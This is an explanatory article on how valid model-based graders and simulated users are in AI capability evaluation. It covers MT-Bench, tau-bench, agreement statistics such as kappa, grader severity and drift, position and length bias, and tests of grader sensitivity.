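# Validity of model-based graders and simulated users in AI capability evaluation

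## What are model-based graders and simulated users, and what would make them valid?

Capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do, such as answering medical questions, writing working software or handling a customer's complaint. Many of these evaluations use a second model to do part of the measuring. A model-based grader scores or compares another model's outputs. Researchers often call it an LLM (large language model) judge. A simulated user is a model instructed or trained to act as the human in a conversation with the model being tested. Because both methods replace people, researchers usually check them against a human reference, meaning human judgments or conversations with real humans.

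Some evaluations need neither method because answers can be checked against a key, as in a multiple-choice exam, or by running tests, as with a program. But much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces 80 two-turn questions, one of which asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Nobody can list the acceptable posts in advance, and older automatic measures, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text, work badly on such questions.

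People can judge the posts, but this takes time and money. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, mention search-engine evaluations that occupy six contractors for two to four weeks and typically cover a few tens of queries. Evaluating conversations has the further difficulty that nobody can exactly repeat a study with human participants, because participants learn from the first round, as Balog and Zhai (2024) point out in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*. A model built next year therefore can't be tested with the same people in the same state. A simulated user starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and in one benchmark from 2024 it cost 23 cents per conversation.

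### How a grader delivers a verdict

In the pairwise format, the grader receives a question and two answers, and either picks the better answer or declares a tie. This format suits fine distinctions, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 pairs for ten models to 780 for forty.

Scoring one answer at a time avoids that growth. The grader marks each answer separately, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *FairJudge* (2026) lists several models trained to do this. Zheng and colleagues expected that marks might shift when the grading model is replaced, and that two answers of slightly different quality might get the same mark. Reward models, which developers train to give an answer a numerical score, also score answers one at a time. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for graders, converts these scores into pairwise choices by treating the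 answer with the higher score as the preferred one.

The remaining format gives the grader a reference answer for comparison, which matters most when a wrong answer can look right. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a grader on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately and went wrong only when shown the flawed answers. Some graders write their own reference answer before seeing the candidate answers. This helps prevent the candidates from misleading the grader, but a grader that cannot solve the problem will compare them with its own wrong answer.

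Both methods predate language models. Ellis Page started scoring school essays by computer in the mid-1960s, weighting surface features such as length so that the totals came close to human marks. In 1997 Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed testing spoken dialogue systems on a simulated caller, which picked each move at random with probabilities that depended on the system's last move. Later simulated users followed hand-written rules. These early simulated users all chose from a short list of actions. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, explain that language models let a simulated user say anything, which makes it usable almost anywhere but also harder to keep within the limits of a real person's knowledge and attention.

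### One customer-service task, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark built around a simulated user. Its retail half contains 500 invented customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The tested model receives the store's written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. It can access the database only through those tools. The simulated customer, originally a version of GPT-4, receives a private instruction and the conversation so far, but not the tool calls. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with a tool-using assistant in much the same way.

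In one task, the model is instructed to play Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight is available, Rossi will accept one without the backlight. The designers included this fallback because they wanted every instruction to permit exactly one correct outcome. The instruction also describes Rossi as detail-oriented and wanting everything addressed in one go.

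The store's policy requires the tested model to identify the customer, and to list the details of any change and get a "yes" before making it. The model must also collect all the items to be exchanged before using the exchange tool, because the tool works only once per order.

Yao and colleagues print the full conversation with GPT-4o as the tested model. The simulated customer opens by mentioning "a couple of exchanges". When asked for an email address, it declines to share one in chat and offers a name and zip code. Its instruction contains no email address, so the simulator improvised a reason for not giving one. It then describes only the keyboard. GPT-4o finds the preferred version out of stock and agrees with the customer on the one without a backlight. After the customer says "yes", GPT-4o calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, and the order's status changes from "delivered"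 to "exchange requested". When the customer brings up the thermostat, the second call returns an error, and GPT-4o passes the case to a human agent.

A short program does the scoring. It compares the final database with the one that the correct action would have produced, here a single exchange covering both items. The reward is a product of two parts,

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0,1\},$$

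where the first part is 1 only if the databases match, and the second only if the tested model's messages contain any information that the task requires. Rossi's task requires none. In another, a customer asks how much money two options would save, and the messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. GPT-4o exchanged one item where the correct outcome had two, so it scores 0.

Yao and colleagues count this as the tested model's error, which is fair because the rule was in its prompt, the customer had said there was more than one exchange, and real customers do not know store policy either. But the result also depended on the simulated customer raising the items one at a time. The test would have been easier if the customer had named both at the start. The database comparison cannot show which of these customers is more realistic.

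Faults in the simulated user's instructions can also cause failures. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations and traced four to a typo or an ambiguity in the simulated customer's instructions. *ReIn* (2026) describes τ-bench as widely used but still had to filter out noisy annotations before building on it. For the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), two annotators reviewed each conversation in a set for mistakes by the simulated user, and separated critical mistakes, which prevent the tested model from solving the task, from harmless ones.

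The benchmark also measures consistency, through a statistic called pass^k: the chance that a tested model succeeds in all of *k* trials of the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all tasks. Six successes in eight trials give 0.75 for a single trial and 15/28, or about 0.54, for two in a row. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models in the 2024 comparison, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single trial and fewer than 25% on eight out of eight. The tested model ran at temperature 0, the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and the simulated user ran at temperature 1. Much of the variation between trials therefore starts with the customer's wording, and pass^k describes the tested model together with this particular simulated user.

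### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it or changes incidental conditions, such as the order in which a pairwise grader sees two answers. Zheng and colleagues show GPT-4 preferring one model's answer when it comes first and the other model's when the order is reversed. Construct validity, by contrast, is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality that evaluators claim to measure.

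A grader can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a hypothetical grader is meant to mark 100 answers for correctness, but it passes every answer longer than 200 words and fails the rest. Of the 60 long answers, 35 are correct, and of the 40 short ones, 15 are correct. The grader gives the same 100 verdicts each time it runs, so it is perfectly reliable. But it is right only about the 35 long correct answers and the 25 short incorrect ones, or 60 out of 100, when tossing a coin would get about 50. Zheng and colleagues found that including a few worked examples in the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent, but cautioned that consistency may not imply accuracy.

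The two kinds of fault also differ in whether more data reduces them. If a grader favours whichever answer comes first, an evaluator can randomise the order, and the effect largely cancels over enough comparisons. A preference for longer answers remains however many comparisons are run, because it biases the results in the same direction each time.

### Validity as an argument

For a driving test or a spelling test, we can at least say what real performance to compare the results with, but a test of anxiety cannot be checked against anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, introduced construct validity for such cases, where no available criterion fully defines the quality of interest. The investigator predicts what the test should and should not correlate with if it measures anxiety, then tests those predictions.

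Human judgments are a fallible measure of whether an answer is good, and on Cronbach and Meehl's account a new instrument can end up better than the criterion first used to validate it. Their example is the thermometer. People first trusted it because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It then proved more regular than touch (samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading), a theory of heat explained why, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. A model-based grader could in principle surpass human judgment in the same way, but it would need regularities, like the melting points, that people can check without relying on the grader. Disagreement alone between a grader and a human panel does not show which is wrong. Thomas and colleagues make this point against both critics and enthusiasts, and recommend comparing the grader and the panel with a "gold" assessor, someone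 who knows the subject and actually had the need that the system was meant to serve.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argued that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test that produced it. One of the two problems he identified is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure. Thomas and colleagues recall that early web-search evaluations used test queries and relevance criteria that did not resemble real web use. As a result, several research teams concluded that links between pages did not help a search engine, when in fact they help enormously. τ-bench has a smaller gap of the same kind, because a model can break the store's policy by issuing a refund without first asking the customer and still score 1.

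Messick's other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which occurs when something other than the quality being measured consistently affects scores. Length is one such influence in the invented grader above. This variance can make a test too hard or too easy. A simulated customer that gets its own instruction wrong adds difficulty unrelated to customer service, while one that gives every relevant detail in a clear first message removes difficulty that the test should include.

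This still leaves an evaluator with an endless list of things to check. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the testing literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing among them, so people collected whatever was convenient. He proposed that evaluators first write down the interpretive argument, the chain of inferences that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision. They then build a validity argument, which gathers evidence for those inferences and concentrates on the most doubtful ones. Under this approach, a score is valid for a stated interpretation and use to the extent that these inferences hold.

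Suppose someone takes the τ-bench result to mean that GPT-4o could resolve about 61% of requests from real retail customers. In Kane's approach, this claim rests on four inferences.

| Inference | What has to be true | Where the methods enter |
|---|---|---|
| From the verdict to the conversation | A passing verdict means that the tested model handled this request properly | The model-based grader, if there is one; in τ-bench a program does this job |
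| From these conversations to others like them | The tasks are a fair sample, and the score would hold up under repetition | Both, as sources of random variation |
| From simulated customers to real ones | The tested model would do about as well with people | The simulated user |
| From the success rate to the capability | Nothing irrelevant to customer service explains the score | Both, through any habit or preference that a tested model could profit from |

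Evidence for one row does little to support the others. For example, if a grader closely matches the verdicts of humans who read conversations with a simulated user, that match doesn't support the third row. The row most in doubt also differs between evaluations. The Hawaii blog post example involves no simulated user because the questions are fixed, so its validity depends almost entirely on the first row. In τ-bench, the first row is comparatively strong and most of the doubt is about the third. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests the third row directly by replacing the simulated customer with people while keeping the tasks, the tested model and the scoring the same.

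People could disagree about what the third row requires. Balog and Zhai require a valid simulated user to behave the way researchers observe real users behaving. The inference in the table strictly needs less, since an oddly polite simulated customer could still produce the right success rate. A simulated customer could also produce the wrong rate despite sounding entirely natural. But matching behaviour gives some reason to expect the results to carry over to tasks that nobody has tried with people, and a matching success rate alone gives much less.

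How much error in the chain is acceptable depends on the intended use. If a simulated customer is too cooperative, and equally so with every tested model, the 61% is too high but the models' ranking may well still be correct. A company could then use the result to choose between two models, but not to decide whether to replace its support staff. If the extra cooperation helps some models more than others, for instance those that rarely ask questions, the ranking is unreliable too.

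## How closely do model-based graders agree with human graders, and with themselves?

Much of the early confidence in model-based graders came from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They had six models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions, then asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers in pairs. GPT-4 compared the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, and two randomly chosen people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

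The 85% agreement rate leaves out ties. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues counted a tie whenever its preference changed with the order, so the 85% excludes all of those pairs. With ties included, agreement between GPT-4 and people fell to 66%. People agreed with each other 63% of the time, and random verdicts would have agreed 33% of the time.

The six models also varied widely in quality, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 agreed with people close to 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs of models and about 70% of the time on the closest pairs. Agreement will probably be nearer 70% when an evaluator is choosing between two leading models.

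### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Two raters can agree often even if neither pays attention to the answers. Suppose two raters mark the same 200 answers, each passes 80% of them, and they agree on 85%.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Rater A fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If their verdicts were unrelated, rater B would still pass 80% of the 160 answers that rater A passes, which is 128 answers. Rater B would also fail 20% of the 40 that rater A fails, which is 8. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on 136 answers, or 68%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

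$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.53.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

Chance agreement rises as the verdicts become more lopsided. The same 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70 if both raters pass half the answers, but only 0.17 if both pass 90% of them. The lower κ is reasonable because a grader can reach high agreement without telling good answers from bad. A grader that passes everything agrees 90% of the time with a person who passes 90% of answers, and its κ is 0.

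κ's correction for chance agreement becomes unstable when almost every case gets the same verdict. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, the ratings of one quality matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet κ was −0.11. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ for this reason and reports raw agreement with two alternative coefficients. One of them, PABAK, sets chance agreement to what it would be if all verdicts were used equally often, so with two verdicts it equals $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the raw agreement. But PABAK still gives 0.80 to the grader that passes everything. No single coefficient solves the problem, because a sample with very few bad answers contains little evidence about whether a grader can recognise one. Publishing the full table of verdicts at least lets readers see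 how few bad answers there were.

An overall κ can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three graders with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The graders' overall κ ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but κ for the seven individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

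### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers, including models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They collected about 541,000 judgments on answer pairs from MT-Bench, JudgeBench, and RewardBench, in which each pair contains a chosen and a rejected answer.

On MT-Bench, the graders' raw agreement with human votes ranged from 79% to 85%. Their κ ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, which was 34 to 41 points below each grader's raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this drop to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. If people and graders use the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) about equally often, chance agreement is one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a κ of about 0.78.

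The rest of the drop probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ appears to include them. The 2023 figures for GPT-4 fit this explanation. Agreement fell from 85% without ties to 66% with them, and 66% agreement with one-third expected by chance gives a κ of 0.49. If so, including ties accounts for about half of the drop and the chance correction for the other half. Either way, a grader reported to have 85% agreement does much worse once "neither is better" is a possible verdict.

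Graders' rankings differed considerably between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. This is partly because graders score so similarly on MT-Bench that tiny differences in κ move a grader several places. GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.4 (2026) reached 83% and 84% raw agreement on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, they reached 67% and 81%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96%.

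A likely explanation is that graders are already close to the highest agreement with human voters that is possible on MT-Bench. Suppose that each voter sides with the majority with the same probability $p$ on every question. Two voters then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.81 when $p$ is about 0.89. Even a grader that always returned the majority's verdict would therefore agree with individual voters only about 89% of the time, and less often if the disagreement is concentrated on a few questions. The same calculation explains how GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other without judging better than a person. Its verdicts only had to match the majority's more often than a typical person's did.

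Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of the models that have it, so their results may not hold for graders that reason at length before giving a verdict.

### The same verdict twice

Test-retest reliability is a grader's agreement with itself when it judges the same items again under the same conditions. Norman and colleagues ran most of their graders three to five times per item and measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can handle more than two sets of ratings. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.

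Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 21 graders, with a test-retest figure of 0.992 on MT-Bench, and it also had the largest position bias. Each answer appeared equally often in both positions, so neither position should have won more than half the time, but one won about 69% of the time. When the order was swapped, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest figure of 0.988, but one position won about 62% of the time. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias.

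Repeating a comparison exactly keeps the answers in the same order, so a bias toward one position produces the same verdict every time. This explains the result that Norman and colleagues call a paradox.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found low agreement even between runs of the same prompt when models rated summaries and ranked conversations. Temperature probably explains much of the contrast with the results of Norman and colleagues, who used temperature 0. They cite earlier work in which graders repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at that setting but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Some of the tasks in *Rating Roulette* also used a five-point scale, which leaves more room for small changes than a choice between two answers.

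### Strict and lenient graders

Two raters can rank essays in the same order and still give very different marks, a difference that essay examiners have long called severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for it in 12 models from four providers, and fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting any data. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and most also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, an older public collection. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times.

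Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human marks on average, on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Yet their correlations with the human marks are similar, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 models fall between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure how harshly a model grades, because subtracting the same number of points from every essay leaves the correlation unchanged.

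The human ENEM marks come from essay-correction websites that do not document their raters, so it is uncertain which model is closest to a proper human standard. But the 219-point difference between models does not depend on the human marks. ASAP provides a better comparison because two trained people scored every essay. Their average marks differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. A range over 11 models will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, but after Sunkavalli adjusted for this, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

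A grader's severity matters most when a score has to clear a fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays in the sample passed on the human marks but failed when Amazon's Nova Lite scored them. Severity can similarly distort a capability evaluation that reports the share of answers meeting some standard. If a grader is equally strict with every tested model, its strictness doesn't change their ranking. A pairwise grader largely avoids the problem because it applies the same standard to both answers.

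On two of the four ASAP essay sets, however, the models marked strong essays down more than weak ones, which narrows the gap between them. Errors in the human marks used to sort the essays can produce the same pattern, so Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one human grader's marks and compared the models' marks with the other's. The pattern remained on those two sets, but it was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth. A grader that marks this way would understate a better model's lead.

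Raters who mark several criteria separately often let a general impression influence every mark, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that models were at least as prone to this as trained people. A second comparison, in which models and people marked the same English essays on the same criteria, found no sign that the models were more prone to it. Asking the models to mark each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

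### When the grader is updated

The audit also compared older and newer versions of five models. All five changes in average score were larger than chance would produce.

| Change of grader | Change in average score on the same essays (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
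| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes go in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet family, so nobody could have predicted the effect of one update from the previous one. An evaluator who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two rounds of testing would see a 133-point drop on identical work.

In four of the five cases, agreement with the human marks clearly shifted along with severity. Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift, which would have made the shifts hard to notice. Monitoring agreement may therefore help detect them, although a fall in agreement does not show whether the new grader is stricter or more lenient.

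All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in the software that serves them may have contributed. Evaluators who rent a grader from a provider are exposed to changes in both the model and that software. They may also lose access to the old version, and then they cannot score new answers with it for comparison with earlier results. During the study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

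### What repetition can and cannot fix

A common response to an unreliable grader is to run it several times and average the scores. Suppose that a grader's score for an answer differs from the right score by a fixed error $b$, which recurs on every run, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of an average over $k$ independent runs is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

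More runs shrink only the second term.

Sunkavalli's ENEM results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If the average of the 12 models is treated as the right score, a single score from one model has a noise variance of 1,877, and recurring errors add another 7,764. About half of the recurring part is the model's general severity, and most of the rest is error specific to how that model scores individual essays. The typical error is therefore $\sqrt{7764 + 1877}$, or about 98 points. Averaging three runs lowers it to about 92, and no number of runs can bring it below 88.

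The models' average is stricter than the human marks, and this calculation misses any error that all 12 models share. Measured against the human marks instead, the typical error of a three-run average was between 165 and 243 points, depending on the model. Some of that error comes from errors in the human marks. The evaluator's choice of a sampling temperature of 0.7 also caused between 38% and 100% of the noise that repetition was reducing.

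The statistics of classical test theory can make this problem harder to see. The theory, developed for exams, treats each score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of errors}}.$$

The ratio depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on the grader's errors. It will be low, even with an accurate grader, if the answers are all about equally good. If a grader makes the same error each time it grades an answer, that error counts as part of the answer's "true score".

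Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this with answers whose correct marks are known. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each containing a random selection from a ten-item checklist, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide which items were present. It returned usable verdicts for 180 of them. Zhu then computed KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others:

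$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of items, $p_j$ is the share of answers credited with item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The formula does not compare verdicts with the truth. KR-20 was 0.522 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct verdicts. Both values are low because Zhu put the items into the answers almost independently of each other.

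In simulations, Zhu kept Haiku's error rate at 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, which moved KR-20 between 0.01 and 0.68. A team could therefore reject a good grader because the test answers were too similar, or raise a grader's apparent reliability by adding terrible answers. Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. Haiku credited 10.4% of the items that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were lenient.

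An evaluator without correct labels can still check whether a grader is consistent by varying the wording of its instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) do this before comparing the grader with people. Zhu considers this the closest existing work to measuring the grader itself, but objects to its rule that a reliability below 0.7 is a sign that a model is unfit to grade. Reliability depends on how varied the scored samples are as well as on the grader.

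### When people disagree about the right verdict

All of these comparisons treat human judgment as the standard, but people also disagree with each other. Evaluators therefore often ask whether a grader agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The ASAP results are mixed on this test. On one of the four essay sets, the best model's marks were slightly closer to one trained rater's marks than a second trained rater's were. On the other three, the second rater's marks were closer, and on one of those the best model's typical error was almost twice the second rater's.

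The test is easy to pass when human raters often disagree with each other. It also compares the grader with only one person, and a grader that matches one person may still be a poor substitute for a panel whose ratings evaluators can average. Averaging ten people's ratings partly cancels their individual quirks, but averaging ten runs of one grader doesn't remove the quirks that all the runs share.

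Human graders sometimes disagree because one of them was careless, and sometimes without either being mistaken. When a participant's vote in the MT-Bench study differed from GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed the participant GPT-4's reasoning. Participants found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. A fluent explanation might have swayed some of them, but in many cases they called GPT-4's verdict reasonable and kept their own, which suggests that they saw more than one defensible verdict.

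Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study how validation is affected when items can have several correct ratings. They call such rating tasks indeterminate. Researchers usually ask each person for one rating and treat the most common one as correct, so they don't learn which other ratings each person would have accepted.

The loss can lead an evaluator to choose the worse grader. Suppose there are 100 online comments, of which 70 are clearly toxic or clearly harmless and 30 could defensibly go either way. Human raters label the clear cases correctly and, forced to choose, call the other 30 "not toxic". Grader A also calls those 30 "not toxic" but gets 15 of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees with people on 85 comments. Grader B gets every clear case right but calls the 30 "toxic", so it agrees on 70. An evaluator who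 picks the grader with higher agreement would choose A, even though A made 15 real mistakes and B made none. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot reveal which sets of ratings people would have accepted, so collecting more of them would not help.

Guerdan and colleagues found the same problem with five commercial models and a public collection of comments. One category in the data combines "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knows how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". They tried several assumptions about that number and measured how consistently each model's decisions about which comments to suppress would match people's. If none of those people would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best grader, with a consistency of 0.61, and Mistral Small scored only 0.06. If 30% would have accepted it, Mistral Small was best with 0.84,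 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.55. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest simple agreement with the majority in both cases.

This matters less for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, than for judgments of helpfulness or style. For those judgments, evaluators can let people mark every rating they consider reasonable, or add an option such as "maybe" with clear instructions for using it. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a grader as three without it.

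## Do graders respond to the quality they are meant to score?

Agreement with people doesn't show what a grader's verdicts depend on. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted the human votes on MT-Bench answer pairs from surface features such as length, punctuation and short letter sequences. Their program couldn't check whether an answer was correct, yet it matched 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. A grader that matches 80% of these votes may be relying partly on the same features.

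A more direct test is to edit an answer and see whether the verdict changes when it should.

### Edits that should and should not matter

Suppose someone asks a model what a flood forecasting study found, and the study has only tentative evidence from one river basin. The grader has to determine whether the answer overstates that evidence.

| Answer | Difference from the original | Should the verdict change? |
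|---|---|---|
| The method may improve forecasts in this basin. | None | |
| In this basin, the method may improve forecasts. | Word order | No |
| The method may improve forecasts in all basins. | Covers more cases | Yes |
| The method improves forecasts in this basin. | Drops the hedge "may" | Yes |

A good grader passes the first two answers and fails the last two. Whether an edit should change the grade depends on the criterion, not on the size of the edit. Replacing "this basin" with "all basins" is enough to make the answer wrong, while a complete rewording could leave the claim intact. A more formal tone doesn't make an answer overclaim, so it should change the score only when the grader is scoring tone.

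Chen and colleagues measure the two requirements separately. If $J(x)$ is the verdict on an answer and $J(Tx)$ is the verdict after an edit $T$, then

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that preserve the quality},$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that change it}.$$

$S$ is the grader's invariance and $R$ is its sensitivity. The two are independent because they concern different edits. A grader that passes every answer has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that reverses its verdict whenever the wording differs has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Neither grader is useful, but averaging $S$ and $R$ would give both of them 0.5.

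This is also why sensitivity can't be interpreted without invariance. A grader that tosses a coin changes its verdict after about half of all edits, whether or not they matter. Moving the cut-off between a pass and a fail can also raise one measure while lowering the other. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each grader for a numerical score, applied their own cut-offs, and compared graders at settings where invariance was at least 0.90.

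The results cover seven graders in four domains, although every edit in the breakdown concerns overclaiming. Three people independently decided whether each edit changed what the evidence would support. On average, the graders changed their verdict after about 32% of the edits that mattered (sensitivity 0.319) and 5.5% of those that didn't (invariance 0.945). They were responding to the quality they were meant to score, but they missed about two thirds of the changes in it. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

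All seven graders detected edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", more often than edits that removed a hedge. The average detection rates were 44.5% and 21%. These graders would usually not penalize a tested model for presenting tentative findings as established facts.

The averages probably understate what the best graders can do, because all seven models are small or inexpensive. Some also gave such coarse scores that few cut-offs were available, and Llama 4 Scout ended up at an invariance of 0.979 while Haiku was at 0.917. Part of the difference in their sensitivity may come from these different cut-offs. The invariance figure of 0.945 covers only changes to formatting, word order and tone. Chen and colleagues dropped the edits that varied length because the annotators could not agree on whether padding a sentence left its claim unchanged.

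In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether graders lower the score when an answer gets worse and keep it the same when the quality doesn't change. They did this before Chen and colleagues presented the first half, sensitivity, as untested. They made 2,400 edited answers, including 516 that deserved the same score as the original. On average, the five graders they tested missed more than half of the drops in quality. Sometimes a grader described the error correctly in its explanation and still didn't lower the score.

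More recent graders show a similar gap even when they are highly accurate. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had graders mark solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 96% to 98% accurate and changed fewer than 1% of their verdicts after neutral edits, but they caught only 41% to 68% of the edits intended to make a solution worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 49% when Qwen 3.8 Max wrote the edits and 68% when Kimi K3 did. A model rather than a person checked that these edits were damaging, so some of the apparent misses may have been harmless edits.

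### Position, length and self-preference

The best-known grader biases are mostly failures of invariance. The strong position biases of Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are exceptions. For 17 of the 21 graders that Norman and colleagues tested, each position's share of wins was within six percentage points of an even split. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points from an even split and the older GPT-4o was 4.5 points from it.

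These averages can hide the effect of answer order on individual pairs. A grader might favour the first answer on some close pairs and the second on others, which would cancel out in the average. Counting the verdicts that change when the answers are swapped avoids this problem. The median grader changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, compared with the 25% to 50% that Norman and colleagues cite from earlier studies.

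Length bias is harder to isolate because longer answers are often better. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every grader. That would make length bias, which worried researchers in 2023, negligible, but the figures are suspiciously low. Even without length bias, random variation across 2,391 pairs, each judged in both orders, would typically produce a correlation of 0.014 or more. This may be because the calculation did not track which answer was in which position, so the two orders cancelled out.

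*Judging the Judges* (2026) avoids this risk by recording whether the longer answer won, whatever its position. It reports large differences between graders when one answer was padded with filler. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the padded answer, scoring +0.44 and +0.40 on a scale where 0 means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. Norman and colleagues had found almost no length bias in any of these four models.

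*Judging the Judges* also tested the opposite case, in which the longer answer was better because the shorter one was a truncated copy of it. All five graders chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was therefore good at recognising missing content even though it was bad at ignoring filler. A single measure of length preference would not show this difference.

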